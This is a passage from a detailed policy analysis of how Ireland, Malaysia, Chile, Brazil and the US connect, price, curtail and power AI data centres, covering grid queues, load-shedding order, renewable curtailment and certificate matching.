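The model predicts discounts like those in South-East Asia when a government badly wants a data centre. A discount need not be a subsidy, because large, steady users cost less to serve per unit of electricity. A price 7% below a typical factory's may still cover the cost of supplying a data centre. The discount becomes a subsidy when the price falls below the cost of the new plants and lines, and an average across many countries cannot show how often that happens.

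The United States has taken the opposite approach, at least in words. On 4 March 2026, President Trump signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The companies promised not to pass the cost of powering their data centres on to other customers, and agreed "to build, bring or buy new power", according to Crampes and Estache's *Towards an electricity industry regulation adapted to data centers* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026). On 23 July the White House extended the pledge to governors, utilities and developers, and said it now covered 80% of the electricity delivered to American homes and businesses, according to HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks*.

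The pledge is voluntary, so a company that breaks it breaks no law. Crampes and Estache noted that when the seven companies signed, nobody knew how it would work in practice. Congress has done little so far to strengthen it. On 21 July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways of making data centres pay their own costs, but regulators could still decide to change nothing.

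The pledge's effect also depends on what counts as new power. A company that buys the output of a distant wind farm may meet the wording of the pledge while gas plants near its site generate more on windless evenings. Renewables reduce exposure to gas prices but change average electricity prices little, according to a working paper by Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang that HEC Paris summarised. The kind of new power also mattered in the Texas modelling, where the increase in household costs fell by almost half when developers could build gas plants beside every data centre.

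Timing is another weakness, since companies build data centres faster than utilities expand the grid, and a promise to pay for a plant does not supply power before the plant exists. A promise to pay for new capacity also does not settle who pays if the company leaves early. In that case, Malaysia's contractual penalty protects other customers better than the American pledge, even though the penalty lasts only six years.

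## Who is connected first and who is cut off in a shortage

Grid companies and regulators decide who gets the last free capacity at a substation and who loses power when supply falls short. They do this through queues and emergency plans, usually without any price. Tariffs and charges only divide the cost of a strained grid. Of the four host countries, Ireland has the most detailed rules for data centres, and under those rules much depends on who applied first.

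### How Dublin closed to new data centres

An Irish connection agreement sets a site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw. The grid company must keep that capacity available even if the site doesn't use it, so a company with a half-empty building can keep later applicants waiting.

On 23 November 2021 Ireland's regulator, CRU, gave the grid companies EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the local lines, new criteria for connecting data centres. According to a ministerial answer in the Oireachtas, the companies had to consider whether the site was in a constrained region, whether it could bring generators or batteries equal to its demand, and whether it could cut its consumption on request. They could offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

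EirGrid then told the industry that it would sign no new agreements in the Dublin region until 2028. It changed this to a case-by-case review after the head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that works to attract foreign investors, intervened, according to Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes*. The government maintained that the direction was not a moratorium, and formally it was not. But by the end of February 2023, the grid companies had still not offered a connection to any new data centre since the direction was issued, as another answer in the Oireachtas confirmed.

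The freeze stopped new contracts, but companies that already had agreements kept them. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts the contracted capacity at 2 GW, mostly around Dublin, while data centres drew an average of about 0.9 GW at the end of 2025. That left roughly 1.1 GW for growth under existing contracts. According to CRU, EirGrid expects these contracts to raise data centres' consumption from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034. The 2025 figure is well above the 7.7 TWh that the statistics office metered, so EirGrid either counts more broadly or expected faster growth.

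### Whether data centres delayed housing in Dublin

The best-documented case of crowding out is Castlebaggot in west Dublin, one of seven bulk supply points (large junctions where the national grid feeds the local network) in the Greater Dublin Area. EirGrid told the energy department in November 2024 that data centres had used up the station's capacity before it was finished, according to documents RTÉ reported on. The area now needs major grid reinforcement, including at Adamstown and Clonburris, where developers are building large housing estates.

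In May 2025 Oonagh Buckley, the most senior civil servant in Ireland's energy department, publicly asked, "Is it housing or is it AI?" The Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, rejected the choice as "not true". Conor O'Connell of the Construction Industry Federation told RTÉ that housebuilders faced significant delays getting grid connections and knew of capacity constraints at substations in the east. ESB Networks replied that capacity limits had caused no backlog in connecting new housing in the South Dublin council area.

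A few months later, the grid companies told the energy minister, Darragh O'Brien, that they couldn't assure power for new housing in north Dublin once the spare capacity had gone. O'Brien replied in October that this could happen within months and "cannot be allowed to arise", according to The Irish Times' *O’Brien warned ESB and EirGrid over house connections* (2025). In November the companies gave assurances for 2026. ESB Networks said it would not reject any housing developer because of network constraints, though some would have to wait for reinforcement work. It also said it had connected 16% more homes in the first eleven months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024.

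These statements contradict one another less than they seem to. A company can refuse nobody, connect more homes than ever and still make particular estates wait for a new transformer. Neither news report names an estate that lost its supply to a data centre, so the claim that data centres have stopped housing is too strong. The evidence that they have delayed it is better, although electric heating, transport and population growth also use up capacity.

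The question keeps returning because data centres have reserved more unused capacity than the planned new homes might need. If a new home with a heat pump adds 2 kW to the evening peak (an assumption for illustration), the 300,000 homes the government wants connected by 2030 would add 600 MW, little more than half the capacity that data centres have reserved but don't yet use. Much of that reserved capacity is in the wrong place to serve any given housing estate, but a grid planner in Dublin has to plan for both the homes and the data centres.

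### The connection policy of December 2025

On 12 December 2025, CRU replaced the 2021 criteria with a policy for all new data centre applications. The requirements depend on the maximum import capacity, measured in MVA (roughly megawatts).

| Maximum import capacity | Generation the data centre must provide |
|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None, though the grid company still checks the location |
| 1 to under 10 MVA | Its own unit on site, registered in the wholesale market and able to cover the whole import capacity |
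| 10 MVA and over | New generation or storage, on site or nearby, that covers the whole import capacity, has its own connection and meter, and sells into the wholesale market |

Every data centre of 1 MVA or more must also meet 80% of its annual demand from new renewable plants in the Republic within six years of starting to draw power. Wind and solar farms that have had state support contracts don't count.

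EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) requires generators whose permits don't limit their running hours, which rules out most emergency diesel sets. The data centre can't open, or increase its load, until these generators are ready.

Planners count only the reliable part of a plant's capacity, which is called de-rating. Suppose a 100 MW data centre runs constantly, uses 876 GWh a year and must get 701 GWh of that from renewables. This takes about 267 MW of wind farms producing 30% of their maximum output over the year. If planners count wind at 10% of its rating, those farms provide 27 MW of the required 100 MW. The company would need 81 MW of gas turbines, counted at 90%, to supply the other 73 MW. (The percentages are illustrative.) The renewable target is annual, so wind power generated in February can make up for a still evening in January.

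This arrangement protects other customers better than a tariff can, because the new load arrives with new supply. The industry objects to the cost. Digital Infrastructure Ireland, a trade group, told CRU that building power plants on site "can double the cost" of a data centre, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market*. CRU also limits these plants to bidding for one-year capacity contracts, which pay generators for being available, while other new plants normally get ten years. Banks will lend less against one year of income than against ten, and *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, a briefing by the Dublin law firm Matheson, notes that the shorter contracts put these plants at a disadvantage.

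### Where there is room

Under the new policy, grid companies judge each site instead of closing a whole region. This has changed nothing in Dublin so far, partly because of the generation requirement.

When a cable or transformer fails, every nearby generator feeds current into the fault, and circuit breakers can interrupt only a limited amount. In Dublin the possible fault current already exceeds what some equipment can handle, so EirGrid can't connect more generators to the city's 110 kV and 220 kV networks until it builds more 400 kV lines. Because a new data centre must bring a generator, EirGrid regards the greater Dublin region as fully constrained.

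EirGrid thinks it could fit 50 to 100 MW of data centres in each of Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150 to 300 MW in all. Substations there need years of refurbishment, and developers should assume that new connections will not be available until the mid-2030s. Companies have expressed interest in building another 6 GW of data centres in Ireland, and the three cities could take at most a twentieth of that. A site that opened in Galway in 2035 would have until 2041 to reach 80% renewable power.

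In 2023 EirGrid estimated that there was room for 300 MW outside Dublin, assuming that the data centres already contracted in the capital would grow no further than 1.3 GW, well short of what their contracts allow.

Data centres below 20 MVA apply to ESB Networks. According to another law firm's briefing, Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026), ESB Networks treats an area as constrained if the new site would leave less than 20% of the area's firm capacity free. This keeps some capacity for homes, shops and schools. The briefing describes no such reserve for the large campuses that apply to EirGrid. When two of those applications compete for the same capacity, the first has priority.

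### What the policy leaves out

The most important omission is the 2 GW already under contract. Those sites need no new power plant or wind farm, and applications made before 12 December 2025 continue under the old criteria.

Another gap is that a company refused an electricity grid connection can connect to the gas network and burn gas on site. RTÉ counted about 16 large data centres that relied on gas for power. CRU says that sites without an electricity grid connection are against national policy, but its decision sets no conditions for gas connections, Matheson notes. CRU has since proposed that new industrial gas customers using more than 50 MW of heat at peak should accept interruptions during gas shortages, according to Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules*. Gas plants that sell into the electricity market would be exempt, so the generators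 that the December policy requires would keep burning gas.

The policy also does not cap the sector's total demand. CRU wants the state to plan where data centres go. In January 2026 the government published an action plan that favours "green energy parks" near new renewable plants, mostly after 2030.

Few projects, if any, can have used the policy yet, because EirGrid published its procedure only on 20 May 2026. A company that applied that day would get an offer in early January 2027, seven and a half months later, if its generators and wind farms already had connection offers. If its generators were only joining the queue, it would wait up to 18 months. In October 2026 an industry lobbyist was still complaining, in The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026), that connection delays deterred investors.

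The High Court may still change the rules. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth argue that the policy breaches Irish and European law and would tie the country to gas for years, according to ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026). The court began hearing the challenge in November 2026. CRU's lawyers replied that its primary role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). EirGrid warns applicants that they proceed at their own risk until the case ends.

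### Brazil's Northeast

The Northeast of Brazil has so much wind and solar power that the grid operator, ONS, regularly orders plants there to switch off. Still, in 2025 ONS refused a request from the wind developer Casa dos Ventos to connect a data centre of about 300 MW at the port of Pecém in Ceará, the site later linked to TikTok. ONS approved the connection after further studies.

ONS had reason to be cautious because in August 2023 the failure of a single line in Ceará spread into a blackout across most of the country. Investigators found that wind and solar plants had supported the grid's voltage much less than the plants' computer models predicted. A large load at the end of long lines pulls the voltage down further when one of those lines fails.

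Brazil used to handle requests for transmission access largely in the order they arrived, which rewards developers who file early for several sites and build on one. A federal decree of December 2025 created a national policy under which companies apply in periodic rounds, back their requests with financial guarantees and compete where capacity is short. Like Malaysia's charge for unused demand, a guarantee makes speculative requests more expensive, but it applies before anyone has reserved a substation. Competition favours whoever can pay most, which will usually be a data centre rather than a bus depot or a food factory.

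### The order of cuts in Ireland

If supply still falls short after EirGrid has called on every plant, imported what it can and paid willing customers to use less, some customers have to be cut off. ESB Networks' *Distribution System Operator Load Shedding Plan* (2022) gives the order of cuts in Ireland.

| Step | Notice | Who reduces demand |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | An hour where possible | Any customers the grid companies ask |
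| Mandatory curtailment | At least an hour | Customers connected at 110 kV or more |
| Emergency disconnection | None necessary | Customers on local lines, in blocks of about 50 MW, up to 1,500 MW |
| Planned rota | At least 12 hours | Three zones in turn, for three to four hours at a time |

Under mandatory curtailment, EirGrid can order data centres and other very large users to cut demand by up to 75%, according to a written answer in the Oireachtas. It issued no such order in the year to May 2024. Data centres use about 900 MW on average, so a 75% cut would free about 675 MW, slightly more than the emergency generators that Ireland bought for about €1 billion could supply.

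Irish officials have told the public that data centres would be cut off first and hospitals and homes last, as WLR FM reported in *Homes to be prioritised over data centres in event of electricity blackouts*. This order holds only if there is an hour's warning of the shortage. EirGrid can forecast a still, cold evening a day ahead and order data centres to reduce their demand. If two large power stations fail within minutes, the plan allows ESB Networks to disconnect ordinary streets without notice. In a long shortage, the companies may also alternate between curtailing large users and disconnecting everyone else. ESB Networks keeps hospitals and other priority customers connected for as long as it can. The risk of disconnection alternates between zones on consecutive days so that no region bears it alone, according to ESB Networks' *Controlled demand reduction*.

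A data centre with backup generators for its whole site risks disconnection without notice if it ignores an order. If its contract gives it a "firm" connection, the grid company must normally supply the full import capacity, but the company may reduce supply to a "non-firm" connection when the network is congested. Under the December policy, the grid companies can make a connection non-firm, or reduce its capacity, if the owner fails to deliver the promised generators or renewables.

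The same policy weakens the order in which users are cut off. New data centres that meet the generation requirement are exempt from mandatory curtailment, on the reasoning that EirGrid can call on their power plants instead. But if a 100 MW data centre's turbine fails on the evening of a shortage, the site still draws 100 MW, and EirGrid can't order it to cut its demand, though it could order an older site to. EirGrid can demand a replacement plant or reduce the site's import capacity, but not in time for that evening.

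### Backup diesel

A regulator can put data centres first on the list of customers to disconnect in a shortage because they have their own generators, usually diesel. A data centre's users may notice nothing when it is disconnected, whereas cutting off a hospital or a block of flats puts people in danger or leaves them in the dark.

A 100 MW site that runs on diesel for four hours burns roughly 100,000 litres, about three road tankers, and people nearby breathe the exhaust. In a shortage lasting several days, the site depends on fuel deliveries, and rarely used generators sometimes fail to start. Under the Irish plan, a company whose generators fail must report it, and ESB Networks takes the failure into account before it disconnects anything.

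Backup power can also cause an emergency. When a line fault makes the voltage dip briefly, data centres all switch to batteries and generators at once to protect their computers. The grid then has far more generation than demand, and its frequency rises. In Ireland the imbalance could exceed 1,150 MW, according to *Energy Regulator Highlights Data Centre Demand as Major Security Risk*, a summary of an official plan published by the campaign group Friends of the Earth. That is about 15% of the island's peak demand of 7.5 GW. In Northern Virginia, one fault in July 2024 took about 1.5 GW of data centre load offline within seconds.

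EirGrid has been limiting the danger through the way it operates the grid, but it told the Irish cabinet that these measures "may soon become exhausted", according to The Irish Times' *Fear of electricity blackouts in Ireland prompts new protocols for data centres* (2026). It has drafted a code to stop data centres disconnecting from the grid during brief faults. The code includes a two-year grace period and still needs CRU's approval. EirGrid will not connect new data centres, even in the west, until existing ones have solved the problem.

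### Cuts in Malaysia, Chile and Brazil

The general emergency rules in the other three countries predate the data centre boom. All three grids have relays that automatically disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls too far, because no human could act quickly enough. The grids differ in how they spread the cuts during a longer shortage.

Peninsular Malaysia's grid code lets the system operator order reductions in demand. Household power cuts happen on local lines, one district after another, but the largest data centres take their power directly from high-voltage lines. Rotating local cuts would therefore miss them unless the operator gave them a separate order. Ireland has a separate order for data centres for this reason. Malaysia has had ample capacity for years and has not had to test how this would work in a shortage.

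Under Chilean law, when the government issues a rationing decree, distributors must spread the shortfall proportionally among customers, and generators must compensate regulated customers for power they fail to deliver. A separate law obliges distributors to protect people who depend on electrical medical equipment at home. The same 10% cut affects customers differently, because a data centre can start a backup generator while a household may be unable to cook. No rationing plan could have protected homes in February 2025, when a fault on a 500 kV line blacked out most of the country although there was no shortage of power.

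Brazil's worst electricity shortage came when its reservoirs ran low. From June 2001 to February 2002, the government gave every customer a monthly electricity quota. Most households had to use 20% less than in the previous year or pay a surcharge, though the smallest users were exempt. Large companies could trade their quotas. Under that system, a data centre with enough money could buy a closed factory's quota and run as usual, while the burden would fall on the factory's workers. Brazil's list of essential services includes hospitals, water treatment and data processing for essential services. A data centre that hosts hospital records could claim to qualify, but one that trains language models would have a weak case.

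### The Texas law

Texas set rules for connecting and cutting off customers of 75 MW or more in Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets grid companies cut their load when the state orders rotating outages, with exceptions for critical services. The grid operator, ERCOT, can also tell large sites with backup generators to use them, or reduce demand, before an emergency reaches that point. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they have requested the same load elsewhere in the state, which makes it harder to hold several places in the queue.

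In a shortage, Texas requires only new sites to cut demand, whereas Ireland can order its older data centres to do so and exempts new ones that bring a power plant. Texas's approach is better for households there in the long run because most of the load has yet to arrive. In Ireland, where 2 GW is already under contract, a rule only for new sites would achieve very little.

### Computing that slows down on request

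A data centre could also reduce its load without burning diesel by doing less computing for a few hours. Much AI work, such as training a small model, can wait that long, but customers' requests can't.

In May 2025 the start-up Emerald AI tested whether AI computing could use less power when the grid is strained. It ran the test in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility, Salt River Project, using 256 AI chips running a mixture of training and inference. Software sorted the jobs by how much delay their users would accept, then slowed or paused the flexible ones and left the urgent ones alone. On a hot day of high demand, the cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours, with no new hardware or batteries, and kept delays within the accepted limits.

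The cluster reduced its load during an actual utility peak, but the cluster was small. At about a kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server, it drew a quarter of a megawatt in total, and a 100 MW site is 400 times larger. The reduction was also a small percentage by Irish standards. A data centre ordered to cut 75% will need its generators, whatever its software can do, and low wind over Ireland can last for days.

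The Phoenix software had many separate jobs to choose from, but a frontier training run, which builds one of the largest and most capable models, is a single job on tens of thousands of chips or more, with nothing less urgent to pause. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) explains that grids rely on households using power at different moments, which keeps the peak of a residential network 30% to 70% below the sum of its customers' separate peaks. The chips in a training run start, stop and save their progress together, so a site's demand can jump by tens or hundreds of megawatts in a second, faster than the grid's usual controls respond. EirGrid has also warned that AI data centres' oscillating demand could make the Irish system unstable. A utility that asks such a site to reduce demand needs a smooth reduction, since a sudden one would resemble the Virginia fault.

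In principle, the operator could lower the power limit of every chip at once. If speed fell in proportion to power, a 25% cut for three hours would delay the run by 45 minutes. Fifty such hours a year would reduce the site's annual computing by 0.14%. If the software can't slow the chips evenly, the operator has to stop the job, lose three hours and restart it, with a large swing in demand at each end. The Phoenix test doesn't show which of these would happen at 100 MW or more. Bashir and colleagues point out that large sites already have the batteries and scheduling software to smooth their demand. They see the two industries' habits as the bigger obstacle, because technology companies put speed above almost everything and utilities can't tolerate mistakes.

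Grid companies could offer earlier connections to data centres that agree to cut their demand on request. Developers would probably value this far more than a discount on their bills. Ireland's December policy gives developers little reason to offer such flexibility, because a data centre of 10 MVA or more has to provide generation or storage for its full import capacity. A company that could cut its computers' demand by a quarter on request would still have to provide the full amount.

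## Whether data centres can run on surplus wind and solar power

Brazil and Chile regularly order wind and solar plants to stop producing, which is called renewable curtailment. Brazil lost an average of 4.25 GW this way in 2025, according to figures from its grid operator, ONS, in S&P Global (2026). Over the year that comes to about 37 TWh, more than four times Brasscom's figure for the electricity used by all Brazilian data centres in 2024. A data centre in Brazil's Northeast or Chile's northern desert therefore looks like a good deal for technology companies that want power and wind farm owners that want customers.

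Other customers could gain too, because a data centre that runs on power that would otherwise be wasted need not raise the wholesale price and still pays network charges. A data centre beside the solar parks takes power before it reaches the crowded lines to the cities. At night, when the parks are idle, those lines have room to bring power back. The same data centre in Dublin or Johor would put far more strain on other customers.

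### How much Brazil and Chile discard, and why

Brazil discarded 0.5% of its potential wind and solar output in 2022, 3.6% in 2023, 9.3% in 2024 and 20.6% in 2025, according to Política por Inteiro's *O Brasil desperdiça energia limpa* (2026). From January to May 2026 it discarded 17.7%, up from 15% in the same months of 2025, according to BNamericas' *Brazil curtailment expected to remain elevated through 2027* (2026). The share for the whole of 2026 will probably be higher than in those five months, because the heaviest cuts of 2025 came between August and October.

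ONS sorts the cuts by three causes: a line is missing or out of service, carrying the power would risk a blackout if something failed, or there is excess supply because the country as a whole can't use all the power on offer. *Brazil has already cut almost 3 GW of average solar and wind* (Freire, 2026) reports that the mix of causes has changed sharply.

| Cause of the cuts in Brazil | January–April 2025 (average MW) | January–April 2026 (average MW) |
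|---|---|---|
| Missing or unavailable lines | 1,150 | 420 |
| Reliability | 591 | 651 |
| Excess supply | 695 | 1,772 |
| Total | 2,436 | 2,843 |

This change weakens the case for the Northeast in particular. If the lines out of the region are full, only customers inside it can use the surplus. If the whole country has too much power, a data centre in São Paulo can use it just as well as one in Ceará, even though plants in the Northeast account for 79% of the energy that ONS cuts. *Cortes de energia renovável crescem 52,7% em 2026* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that Donato da Silva Filho, head of the consultancy Volt Robotics, disputes the official labels. He argues that a cut isn't due to oversupply if the short-term price is high and thermal plants are running at the time. If he is right, some of the cuts labelled as oversupply are really caused by congestion, or by thermal plants that can't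 reduce their output, and location matters more than the table suggests.

Much of the surplus comes from rooftops. Canal Solar counts 53.65 GW of small-scale solar panels in Brazil and only 23.61 GW in large solar parks. ONS can switch off the parks remotely, but not the small-scale panels. Volt Robotics attributes 52% of the surplus it analysed to small-scale panels. On Sunday 7 June 2026 the surplus was so large that ONS used an emergency plan for excess power on local distribution networks, as it reported to the regulator in *Relatório de Acionamento do Plano de Gestão de Excedentes de Energia* (2026). It used the plan again in August.

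Chile discarded 6.08 TWh of wind and solar power in 2025 and a record 2.68 TWh in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures from the renewable energy association Acera in Sxcoal's *Chile's solar and wind curtailment hits record in Jan-Jul 2026* (2026). Acera says that wind and solar would have supplied 49.4% of the country's electricity in 2025 without the cuts, instead of 42.4%, so Chile lost about 14% of their potential output. It blames full lines, too little demand in sunny hours and a system that can't adjust fast enough, above all in the north. The consultancy Deloitte places the bottleneck at substations that can't take in all the electricity available from plants (Vera, 2026).

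### Who bears the loss

Plant owners bear most of the loss when wind and solar output is cut. Volt Robotics estimates that the cuts lost Brazil's 1,500 large wind and solar plants R$6.5 billion in 2025, according to NeoFeed. NeoFeed also reports that the rating agency Fitch expected the cuts to reduce the operating earnings of one generator, Serena, by 11%. Law 15,269 of November 2025 offers partial relief. It covers past cuts due to missing transmission lines or reliability, if the company drops its lawsuits. For future cuts, according to the law firm BMA, it clearly covers only those due to missing lines, though reliability cuts may qualify under some conditions. Plants receive no compensation for cuts due to excess supply, which are now the largest category.

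Electricity customers also bear part of the loss. They fund the compensation through a charge, and they can lose the refunds that wind and solar farms normally owe them for delivering less than their contracts promise. In January 2026 the regulator, Aneel, suspended these refunds for 90 days where cuts had caused the shortfall (Hein, 2026, *ANEEL Suspends reimbursements for power generation cuts for 90 days*). A data centre that used the surplus would therefore help the plants' owners most and households a little.

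### A 100 MW data centre beside a solar park

A constant load of 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. Chile's solar parks averaged about 24% of their full output in March 2026, judging by the figures in pv magazine's *Solar PV accounted for 29% of electricity generation in Chile in March* (2026), so a park would need a capacity of about 417 MW to produce that much. Suppose, for simplicity, that it runs from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m., producing 120 MW in the first two and last two hours and 320 MW in the six hours between.

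Now suppose the line to the city can carry 220 MW. Without the data centre, the park has to discard 100 MW for six hours a day, or 600 MWh. That is a quarter of its output, about the share that plants in Ceará lost between January 2025 and September 2026, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Curtailment trava R$ 11 bi em investimentos no Ceará* (2026). The data centre can use all of this surplus, which covers a quarter of its needs. A battery would add nothing, because no surplus is left to store.

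Real surpluses vary from day to day. Volt Robotics (2026) found in its review of 2025 that Brazil's peak on Sundays, when shops and factories close. So suppose instead that the line can carry all the park's output on half the days and only 120 MW on the rest. The park still loses a quarter of its output over the year, but it now loses 200 MW at a time, and the data centre can use only half of that. The surplus covers 12.5% of the data centre's needs. A battery that takes in the other 100 MW for six hours and returns 85% of the energy raises this to 23%.

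The data centre could also buy the park's ordinary output as the park produces it.

| What the data centre uses | Share of its energy |
|---|---|
| Surplus only, equal every day | 25% |
| Surplus only, on half the days | 12.5% |
| Surplus on half the days, with a 600 MWh battery | 23% |
| Any of the park's output, as it is produced | 42% |
| The same, with a battery that delivers 400 MWh | 58% |
| The same, with a battery that delivers 1,400 MWh and a park 10% larger | 100% |

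In the last three rows, the data centre takes power that the line could have carried to other customers, who then have to be supplied by other plants. The setup in the last row also needs a battery about an eighth the size of all the storage operating in Chile at the end of July 2026, and it works only on a day as sunny as the average March day. Winter days are shorter, so a real site would need a larger solar park or power from the grid.

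Wind makes surplus power more useful to data centres in Brazil, since it also blows at night and wind farms account for 63% of the output that the country discards. But Brazil discards power mostly during the day. On the Sunday in November 2025 that Canal Solar describes, the limits on wind and solar plants tightened between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m.

A data centre has to draw any power that surplus wind and solar don't supply from the grid, much of it around sunset, when other plants already have to raise their output steeply within a few hours. Siffert and Rocha (2026) analyse this problem for the government research institute Ipea. To secure enough capacity, Brazil contracted 19 GW in a 2026 auction, about half of it from existing thermal plants, according to Brandao and Nivalde (2026) in *Leilão de reserva de capacidade, PLD e curtailment*. A 100 MW data centre adds 100 MW to the evening requirement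 even if it runs entirely on surplus power at noon.

### Why most data centres still go to the cities

Chile's data centres are clustered around Santiago, and most of Brazil's are in the state of São Paulo. The site at Pecém in Ceará is the best-known exception, and its location has as much to do with undersea cables and tax incentives for exporters as with wind.

One obstacle to running data centres only on surplus wind and solar power is the price of computers. If AI servers cost US$30 million per megawatt of power they draw and last five years, they cost US$6 million per megawatt a year, compared with about US$0.5 million for electricity at US$60 per MWh. Running only when surplus power was free, for six hours a day, would save US$0.13 million a year on electricity for those hours but waste US$4.5 million worth of computing. A company with these costs will put a constant power supply ahead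 of free but intermittent power.

Distance adds a delay that matters to some customers. Light in a glass fibre needs at least 24 milliseconds to travel from São Paulo to Fortaleza and back. Someone chatting with an AI model wouldn't notice, but a bank that copies each transaction to a second site before confirming it would. Ordinary cloud computing therefore stays near its customers, while AI training and much inference could move. The grid can still be an obstacle, as ONS's initial refusal at Pecém showed.

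Power can also be cheap outside the surplus regions. In October 2026, after heavy rain, the wholesale cost at Alto Jahuel, a substation that helps supply Santiago, averaged about US$7 per MWh, the lowest monthly level since November 2002 (Peña, 2026, *Costos marginales de la electricidad alcanzan el nivel más bajo*).

A data centre may also outlast the surplus. Brazilian developers handed back 923 solar projects totalling 40.6 GW in 2026, mainly because of the cuts. A consultant quoted by BNamericas expects the surplus to shrink gradually from 2027 as demand grows and new lines and storage open. The research firm Wood Mackenzie forecasts 8% curtailment in Brazil by 2035, according to PV Tech's *Brazil forecast to hit 8% curtailment by 2035 amid renewable energy transition*. In Chile, batteries already store some of the midday power that a data centre could use. PV Tech's *Energy storage alleviated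 solar PV, wind curtailment increase in Chile in 2025* (2026) reports that the country would have discarded 8 TWh in 2025 without batteries, instead of 6. The battery capacity under test in July 2026 would more than double the fleet.

ONS is more pessimistic, projecting cuts to wind and solar output of up to 40 GW between 2027 and 2030 (*Brazilian grid operator expects PV, wind curtailment to reach 40 GW*, 2026). That must refer to the worst hours, because Brazil's average consumption is only about 74 GW. The two forecasts are compatible if the surplus grows very large on sunny Sundays and disappears for most of the week, which would make it of little use to computers that run all the time.

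### Matching by the year and by the hour

A company can call a data centre "100% renewable" without using any surplus wind or solar power. The owner of a renewable plant can issue a certificate for each megawatt-hour the plant produces, and customers can buy these certificates separately from the electricity. Under annual matching, the company buys as many certificates as the megawatt-hours it used that year. Under hourly matching, renewable plants have to cover its consumption in each hour. The 417 MW solar park produces enough certificates to match all of the data centre's annual consumption, but without a battery its power covers only 42% of that consumption.

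*Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) calls the uncovered part the timing wedge, which in the example is 58%, or 1,400 MWh a day. The paper shows that under full annual matching, the wedge always equals the clean power produced beyond the data centre's needs in other hours. In the example, the park produces a daytime surplus of 1,400 MWh. Somebody else may use this surplus, or the operator may discard it, but it can't replace the gas burned for the data centre at night.

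The model compares three ways of buying clean power. Certificates bought on their own leave the data centre's whole load uncovered, because they do not change when the power arrives or, the model assumes, how many plants exist. Their price is too low to pay for a new plant, and most of the money goes to existing plants. A long-term contract for a new plant's output gets the plant built but leaves the night uncovered. An on-site plant with enough storage can cover the whole load, and the model predicts that this option adds the most new capacity, because the developer takes the least risk and can borrow more cheaply.

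To look for effects on a real grid, the researchers used the release dates of large AI models. Companies don't disclose when and where they train models, so the researchers assumed that a company's data centres ran heavier workloads in the months around a release. They then compared changes near those data centres with changes elsewhere in the United States over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. One dataset covers the hourly output of fossil-fuel plants from 2021 to 2023, with 19 model releases. Another is a monthly index of power quality, which counts surges, dips and outages, for about 70 utilities.

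A fossil-fuel plant within 20 miles of such a data centre produced 6.3 MWh more per hour two months before a release and 5.2 MWh more two months after, an increase of 2% to 3% on the average plant's 218 MWh an hour. Power quality worsened by about as much as it would in going from one outage a year to one and a half or two. Where data centres had their own generation, power quality improved.

These results support part of the argument, since companies that advertise annual matching do seem to raise fossil generation around their sites. But the researchers had no record of which data centres used certificates and which used contracts, so they could not compare the two, and they say they did not test whether certificates lead to new plants. The finding on local generation rests on 87 sites out of more than 12,000. The data record whether a site has its own plant, regardless of fuel, so the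 finding is stronger evidence for on-site power in general, which is often gas, than for solar with batteries.

The design also has a weakness. The method assumes that the two groups of plants follow the same trend before a release, and a joint test found no significant difference between them. But the estimated effect of training is a significant difference between the groups two months before the release, so it is hard to treat the pre-release gap as both a check on the method and a result.

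The estimated rise of up to 25% in wholesale prices deserves the least weight of the study's figures. It applies to one zone of the PJM market, ComEd, while the figure for a second zone, AEP, is less than 2%. The researchers calculated the rise rather than observing it, dividing the estimated increase in demand by the responsiveness of supply, which they put at 31.64 for ComEd. By that formula, a 25% price rise would require demand to grow by about 800%. If 31.64 is a percentage, the required growth is a plausible 8%, but the paper doesn't present it as one.

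The timing problem doesn't depend on these estimates, though its effects differ between grids. Chile burns coal and gas at night. Brazil often generates hydropower from reservoirs, which uses no fuel that night but leaves less water for a dry month, when gas may have to replace it.

### Ireland's rule on new wind and solar

Ireland's December 2025 policy goes beyond certificates by requiring new renewable plants to match 80% of a new data centre's annual electricity use. Bonserio and Daly of University College Cork modelled the policy's possible effects in *Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy* (2026). They took an official projection of Irish demand and added 5.8 GW of data centres between 2026 and 2040, a figure from the regulator's survey of what the industry might build. They assumed each site would run on fossil fuel for its first six years and on 80% renewable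 power after that.

| | 2030, official projection | 2030, with the new data centres | 2040, official projection | 2040, with the new data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres' share of electricity demand | 25% | 38% | 24% | 55% |
| Renewable share of electricity | 77% | 65% | 90% | 77% |

Gas use for electricity is twice the official projection in 2030 and five times the projection in 2040, even though every site eventually complies with the rule. Under the model's assumptions, a 100 MW site running at 80% of capacity emits about 280,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year while it depends on gas, and 56,000 tonnes a year afterwards.

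The model probably overstates how much will be built and how soon. If companies built only the 300 MW that EirGrid thinks could fit outside Dublin from the mid-2030s, the effect would be about a twentieth as large as the model estimates. The 2030 column in particular shows what the policy would allow if the grid had enough room, which it doesn't.

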